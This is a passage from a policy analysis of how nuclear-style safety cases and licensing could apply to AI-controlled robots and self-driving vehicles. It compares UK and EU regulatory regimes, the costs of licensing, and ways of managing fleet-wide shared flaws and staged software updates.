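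This changes an operation, so it is a modification under LC22. A fire in the press could give a worker 40 mSv, so the licensee puts the modification in the second category. Independent reviewers and the nuclear safety committee consider the proposal, the licensee informs ONR, and a senior manager authorises the change. If ONR had ordered the shutdown under LC31, the licensee would also need ONR's consent to restart.

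The robot resumes two weeks after it stopped, with an operator approving every pick for the first month. It needs no new 30,000-pick trial, because the network and hardware are unchanged and the tray again holds only the kinds of waste in the original test. The licensee adds an operating rule that bans closed tins from the tray while the arm has power. It also gives operators a picture list of accepted items so that they can report any other item on the day it first appears.

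During the two weeks, operators sort the waste by remote control, which they can do only if they have kept in practice. Participants in ONR's sandbox worried that people would lose such skills by relying on AI. A day of manual sorting each month would help prevent this.

The press stays locked for longer because loose batteries already use up the whole allowance of one fire in 100 years, leaving none for extra batteries hidden in tins. Pressing resumes only when the other building has gone back to bags and the operators have found no tins for a month.

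## Using the approach for robots outside nuclear sites

The sorting robot is easier to justify than most robots because it works alone in a sealed cell that one company controls. A robot in a warehouse or a kitchen has less isolated and less controlled surroundings, so its safety case would need other evidence to provide the same assurance, or would have to make weaker claims.

### What other places lack

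Much of a nuclear safety case depends on six features of a licensed site. The table shows roughly how far safety cases for four other robots could depend on the same features.

| | Warehouse robot | Hospital delivery robot | Home humanoid | Self-driving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled boundary | Yes, if a fence keeps people out | Partly: patients share the corridors | No | No, though software can restrict it to certain roads |
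| Trained people | Staff, often temporary | Staff, but not patients | Nobody | At most one licensed driver |
| One accountable operator | The employer | The hospital, with its contractors | Unclear | Companies named under a 2024 Act |
| Few machines | Hundreds on a site | A handful in each hospital | Possibly millions | Thousands |
| Specialist regulator | None for robots | None for robots | None for robots | A vehicle agency that is building up expertise |
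| Known materials | Mostly boxes | Medicines, samples, linen | Anything from bleach to a baby | Whatever is on the road |

A warehouse robot that works inside a fence still has most of the benefit of a boundary. Its engineers can still work back from the harm, which is now injury to a person inside the fence rather than damage to a sealed can. Where people and robots share the floor, keeping the robot's energy low can partly replace the fence. A 50 kg hospital robot moving at 0.5 m/s has about 6 joules of kinetic energy, much less than the sorting arm at 1 m/s. A 1,500 kg car at 30 mph has about 135,000 joules, and slowing it enough to make it harmless would leave it too slow to be useful.

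Cutting power to a two-legged robot makes it fall over, so the emergency stop that protects the cans in the cell would create a hazard in a living room. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops 80 cm, it would hit the floor, or a toddler in its way, with about 470 joules of energy.

Another advantage of the cell is that instruments can detect many of its hazards. A gamma detector measures radioactivity without having to recognise the object it comes from. A humanoid robot making a sandwich for a child with a peanut allergy has no such check if its network misidentifies the jar. A barcode reader would help, but not if somebody had refilled the jar with something else. At the 2024 workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, a group discussing robots for inspecting railway lines raised a similar difficulty with trespassers, whom people can often deal with better than a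 robot can.

Training helps only the people who receive it. A porter can learn what a hospital robot does at a blocked door, but a confused patient may grab hold of the robot. Even a qualified person can be relied on for only a little in a safety case, as cars show. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, some cars will need a "user-in-charge", who must be awake, sober and in the driving seat but need not watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) cites a UN rule for automated lane keeping that gives this person at least ten seconds to take over, after which the car must stop itself. The slowest driver in the simulator experiment described earlier took 25.7 seconds, so a car needs to be able to stop without help.

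The home also lacks anyone with the legal duty that a safety case is meant to discharge. The ALARP duty in the 1974 Act falls mainly on employers, and a householder who buys a humanoid is not an employer. The maker has duties as a seller of products, but once the robot is in the home, nobody controls the building, the people and every modification as a nuclear licensee does. A licensing law for home robots would first have to create a dutyholder.

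Large numbers also help, because a big fleet builds up operating experience quickly. Ten thousand warehouse robots that each make 1,000 picks a day complete 10 million picks in a day, which would take the sorting cell 500 years. A company with a big fleet can therefore support claims about its network that no nuclear site could support by testing, provided it records the failures and the warehouses are reasonably alike.

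### Four regimes compared

Regulators outside the nuclear industry have already had to decide whom to authorise and on what evidence. The spaceflight regime requires an ALARP safety case, and the other regimes have some of the same elements.

| Regime | Who or what gets permission | What the applicant must show | Who checks | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK spaceflight | Launch operators, return operators and spaceports | Risks are ALARP and the remaining risk is acceptable | Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) | The CAA applies the same principles to a revised safety case |
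| Automated Vehicles Act | A vehicle or type, backed by a responsible company; also an operator if no user-in-charge is needed | The vehicle drives safely and legally in stated places and conditions | Vehicle Certification Agency, then a regulator of vehicles in use | The government has yet to settle when an update needs new authorisation |
| UK defence policy on AI | Each use of AI | Acceptable ethical risk, and reliability within a defined setting | Officials inside the Ministry of Defence | Staff reassess the risk if scope or outputs change materially |
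| EU Machinery Regulation | A product, before sale | It meets the Regulation's safety requirements | The maker, or an independent body for some machine learning | A business that makes a substantial unplanned change takes on the maker's duties |

Spaceflight licensing is the regime most similar to nuclear regulation. Under the CAA's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* (2021), staff assess whether an applicant has reduced the risk to people who are not on board to ALARP, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The second test matters when an applicant has done everything practicable and the launch is still too dangerous. For comparison, the CAA cites the limits used in the United States and Australia, which allow an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches, and in France, which allows one in 50,000. As in ONR's regime, the applicant does not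 need a detailed cost-benefit analysis and cannot use a lack of money as a reason to omit a safety measure.

So Parliament has already applied ALARP licensing to another industry, but rockets have a lot in common with reactors. Few are launched, specialists run them, and the operator can choose a remote site and clear the area. The precedent would be more useful for regulating one large, dangerous robot than thousands of small ones.

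The Automated Vehicles Act fits mass production better because it divides responsibility. An "authorised self-driving entity" must keep the vehicle up to the legal standard throughout its life, including by updating its software. Where no user-in-charge is needed, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns or passengers in trouble. The regulator will be able to fine either company, or suspend or withdraw its permission. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents without assigning blame.

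Much of this regime is unfinished. The government aims to implement the Act fully by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in early September that nobody had used it. London's first robotaxis run under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. Their trial involves up to 15 cars and lasts one year (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

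Responsibility for the driverless permits is also split. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants them but needs the consent of Transport for London, which had not said when it would publish guidance on its decisions. An applicant could therefore satisfy the government about the car without knowing what Transport for London would require for its consent.

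In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, the government proposes a safety standard for how self-driving vehicles behave. They should be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The ten draft principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within design limits. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles meet it.

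The distance that a trial without deaths would have to cover supports that decision. Britain has about one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. A fleet with no deaths at all would need to drive about 600 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Fifteen cars each driving 100 miles a day would take about 1,100 years to cover that distance.

Examiners can test behaviour much sooner, but the government then has to assume that a car that drives carefully in tests will also have fewer accidents. That is a bigger assumption for a network than for a person, and only records from the road can confirm it. A draft UN regulation would partly address this by requiring makers to have a safety management system and a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. In June 2026 the government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027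 if adopted. Vehicles on British roads may therefore come to need safety cases similar to nuclear ones as part of the approval of each vehicle type, without a separate case for each street.

Defence researchers have proposed a new certificate for the robot's own decisions. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use the example of a handgun. Its design and maintenance records show that it is safe to operate, and training shows that the soldier can operate it safely. If software decides when to fire, neither the records nor the training covers that decision, so they suggest certifying that the weapon is "safe to operate itself safely". *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, also by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, sets out a version in which a system first gets interim accreditation for a particular environment. It earns full accreditation through extensive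 safe use and can lose it at any time. Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely* describes a framework that researchers are still testing in workshops, in an area with no existing policy.

The Ministry of Defence already has a general policy on military AI. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires teams to limit a system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function, and to withdraw the system if it behaves unacceptably. The ministry checks compliance internally. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

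In the ministry, the seniority of the person who approves a project depends on the risk that remains when all the controls work as intended. The most serious cases go to one of its top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. ONR's method of classifying modifications largely leaves such controls out. This suits learned components better, because under the ministry's rule a team that overestimated how well its limiter works would also reduce the scrutiny of its project, so people would be less likely to notice the mistake.

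The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers most robots sold in the EU but not ordinary road vehicles. Makers can usually declare compliance themselves, but an independent body must be involved when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is arguable whether that phrase covers networks frozen before sale. The Regulation also forbids such a control system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. This limit is similar to the written description of the sorting robot's task and place, but a maker has to write it without having seen the buyer's building. The Regulation does not apply in Great Britain, but British makers must follow it to sell in the EU.

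### Reasons to require permission first

A nuclear-style licence would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to use the robot. With many ordinary products, the maker can start selling once it has declared that they comply, and an official who wants one withdrawn then needs evidence against it. For a learned component, the maker has most of that evidence. The official does not have the training images, the results of the failed versions or the robot's logs, so it is more sensible to require proof from the maker than from the official.

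Permission before use matters most for products that sell quickly. Suppose a home humanoid seriously injures someone once in every 1,000 years of operation, and its maker sells 10,000 a month. In the first year, the robots would accumulate about 60,000 years of operation and injure about 60 people, some of them before anyone had linked the earlier cases. A year's trial with 1,000 robots would cause an average of one injury and have about a 63% chance of revealing the problem. The trial could still miss it, but fewer people would be injured while the maker looked for problems.

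Letting makers choose their own safety measures is attractive because robots differ so much. A legal limit on gripping force might suit a warehouse arm but prevent a hospital robot from helping a patient to stand. Under a goal-setting licence, one maker could use a weak motor, another a padded arm and a third a fence, as long as each showed that its measure worked.

All of this is harder to achieve with penalties after an accident. The threat of damages may deter a large company, but a start-up with one product can go bankrupt and leave its robots in people's homes with nobody to update them. The Automated Vehicles Act deals with this by requiring the responsible company to be in good financial standing, and a licence for humanoid robots could require the same.

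### Reasons not to copy the nuclear regime

Cost is the obvious objection. ONR has roughly 700 staff and spends around £100 million a year, or about £650 per employee per working day, and recovers most of this in charges to the industry. If a robot's safety case took 30 days to assess, the fee at that rate would be £19,500, and the company would probably spend far more on writing the case. A nuclear site could easily afford this. For a £20,000 humanoid, assessing each robot separately would nearly double the price, but assessing the model once would add 39p per robot if it sold 50,000.

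There would also be too few assessors. If 10,000 workplaces each submitted a case that took 30 days to assess, the total would be 300,000 days, nearly twice what ONR's whole staff can work in a year. Few people understand both safety cases and neural networks, and robot makers can usually pay them more than a regulator can.

Delay is another problem. ONR typically takes three months to decide on a change, and a robot company may release several versions of its software in that time. New sites take much longer. Sizewell C applied for its site licence in June 2020 and received it in May 2024, although ONR had finished most of its assessment by 2022 and the later wait was partly due to issues with the company's ownership and its land.

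Delaying a robot can lead to deaths if it is safer than what it replaces. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year. If self-driving vehicles did 1% of the driving and halved the death rate for that driving, each year's delay would lead to about eight more deaths. But the benefit is uncertain. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims before the London Assembly Transport Committee. The committee doubted that American results would apply to London's streets.

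Licensing may also cost more than the robot is worth. Spayne and colleagues found that assuring an autonomous military system can cost far more than using people or simpler automation. They argue that each project should decide early whether it needs autonomy at all, and they warn against creating an "assurance cottage industry" where none is required. Their argument concerns weapons and other safety-critical systems, but a hospital that wants a robot to carry linen could also conclude that autonomy is not worth the cost of assuring it.

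The nuclear regime is also hard to apply elsewhere because it relies on a capable licensee. A hospital could not maintain a design authority that understood the robot's network. If the law required a full safety case from every hospital, most would buy one from the vendor and file it away, much as the RAF's outsourced case for the Nimrod ended up on a contractor's computer.

These objections are strong against a separate licence for every workplace, but much weaker against one permission for a model that a company intends to sell by the thousand, because the cost per robot is small and the regulator has only one safety case to read.

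### What to license, and above what risk

Parliament could license the machine, its maker, its operator or the place where it works. Inspecting each machine, as the annual MOT test does for cars, can find worn brakes and loose bolts. But it adds little to what is known about the neural network, because every copy has the same one. A licence for the maker covers training and updates, but the maker does not control what customers do with the robot. An operator knows the building and the people in it but can rarely judge the network. Licensing the place works only for robots that stay there.

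A fenced warehouse robot may not need a new licence, because the employer already has an ALARP duty and the fence works whatever the network does. For a hospital robot, the regulator could approve the model and leave the hospital to show that its corridors meet the conditions of that approval. The maker of a humanoid robot for the home would have to be the main dutyholder, and should remain so as long as it sends updates or controls the robot remotely. For self-driving vehicles, the split in the Automated Vehicles Act seems sensible, with one company responsible for the driving and another for the journey.

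The law must also define which robots need permission. The *Nuclear Installations Act* sets its scope largely by kind of installation, which avoids arguments over risk estimates. A similar list for robots might include those that move among the public without supervision and carry more than a certain amount of energy. A threshold based only on the worst possible accident would cover far too many robots, since almost any useful robot could kill somebody.

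A limit on the risk to one person has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the number of robots. ONR's basic safety level for accidents is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If a million homes with an average of 2.4 people each had a humanoid that just met that level, about 240 people would die every year. At the basic safety objective of 1 in a million, the figure would be two or three. The threshold should therefore consider the expected harm from all copies of a model as well as the risk to one household. A university with 50 research robots would then face lighter duties than a company with a million in people's homes, and a growing company could see in advance when stricter duties would begin.

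### When every robot has the same flaw

Even the total expected harm doesn't show how likely a fleet's accidents are to happen together. Suppose 10,000 identical warehouse robots each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are unrelated, there will be about 100 a year, and hardly ever fewer than 70 or more than 130. If instead they all come from one flaw in the shared network, which a bad update would trigger everywhere at once, there is a 99% chance of no accidents in a year and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average is still 100, and the risk to each worker is the same.

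Regulators normally treat the second situation as worse. The CAA notes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and wants its staff to consider this when they judge gross disproportion. Its guidance and ONR's targets for accidents that kill 100 or more people both concern single accidents. A law for robots would have to treat 10,000 accidents in different warehouses on the same morning as one event if they had one cause.

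A single safety case could cover such a fleet if it had three parts:

- **The model.** The maker justifies the network, the physical limits and the conditions in which customers may use the robot.
- **The workplace.** The operator shows that its building meets those conditions, much as a reactor that has passed generic design assessment still needs a case for its site.
- **The fleet.** The maker shows how it would learn of a hazardous movement at one site, who could stop every robot, how quickly, and what would happen next.

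Stopping a whole fleet of robots can cause harm, which is not a concern for the sorting robot because stopping one cell harms nobody. A hospital that loses all its delivery robots at noon needs enough porters to move the medicines. A thousand robotaxis that stop where they are may block ambulances, so the maker might need a way to finish journeys slowly or move the cars to the kerb. Attackers could also target the system that stops the fleet, so it needs at least as much protection as the software updates.

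The maker should also declare any pretrained model that it adapted. Two companies that adapted the same model may have inherited the same flaw, and a regulator that licensed them separately might stop one fleet and leave the other running.

Updates should reach the fleet in stages. Larger stages are faster but riskier. Suppose a new version runs on 100 robots for a month without a hazardous movement, and the maker then extends it to 1,000. The larger group will make ten times as many movements in a month, so under the rule for clean trials, the first month's record is compatible with up to 30 hazardous movements in the second. If the maker only doubled the number of robots each month, that limit would be six, but reaching the whole fleet of 10,000 would take seven months, compared with two for tenfold steps.

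If the rollout finished in October, neither schedule would catch a flaw that only Christmas wrapping paper triggers. The maker could keep a tenth of the robots on the previous version, so that some could keep working if the new one had a fault. That would not help with a flaw in both versions, and it would leave those robots exposed if the update fixed a security hole. An urgent security fix cannot wait seven months. The safety case should therefore specify which updates may skip stages, and what lower limits on speed or force will apply until the new version has built up its own operating record.
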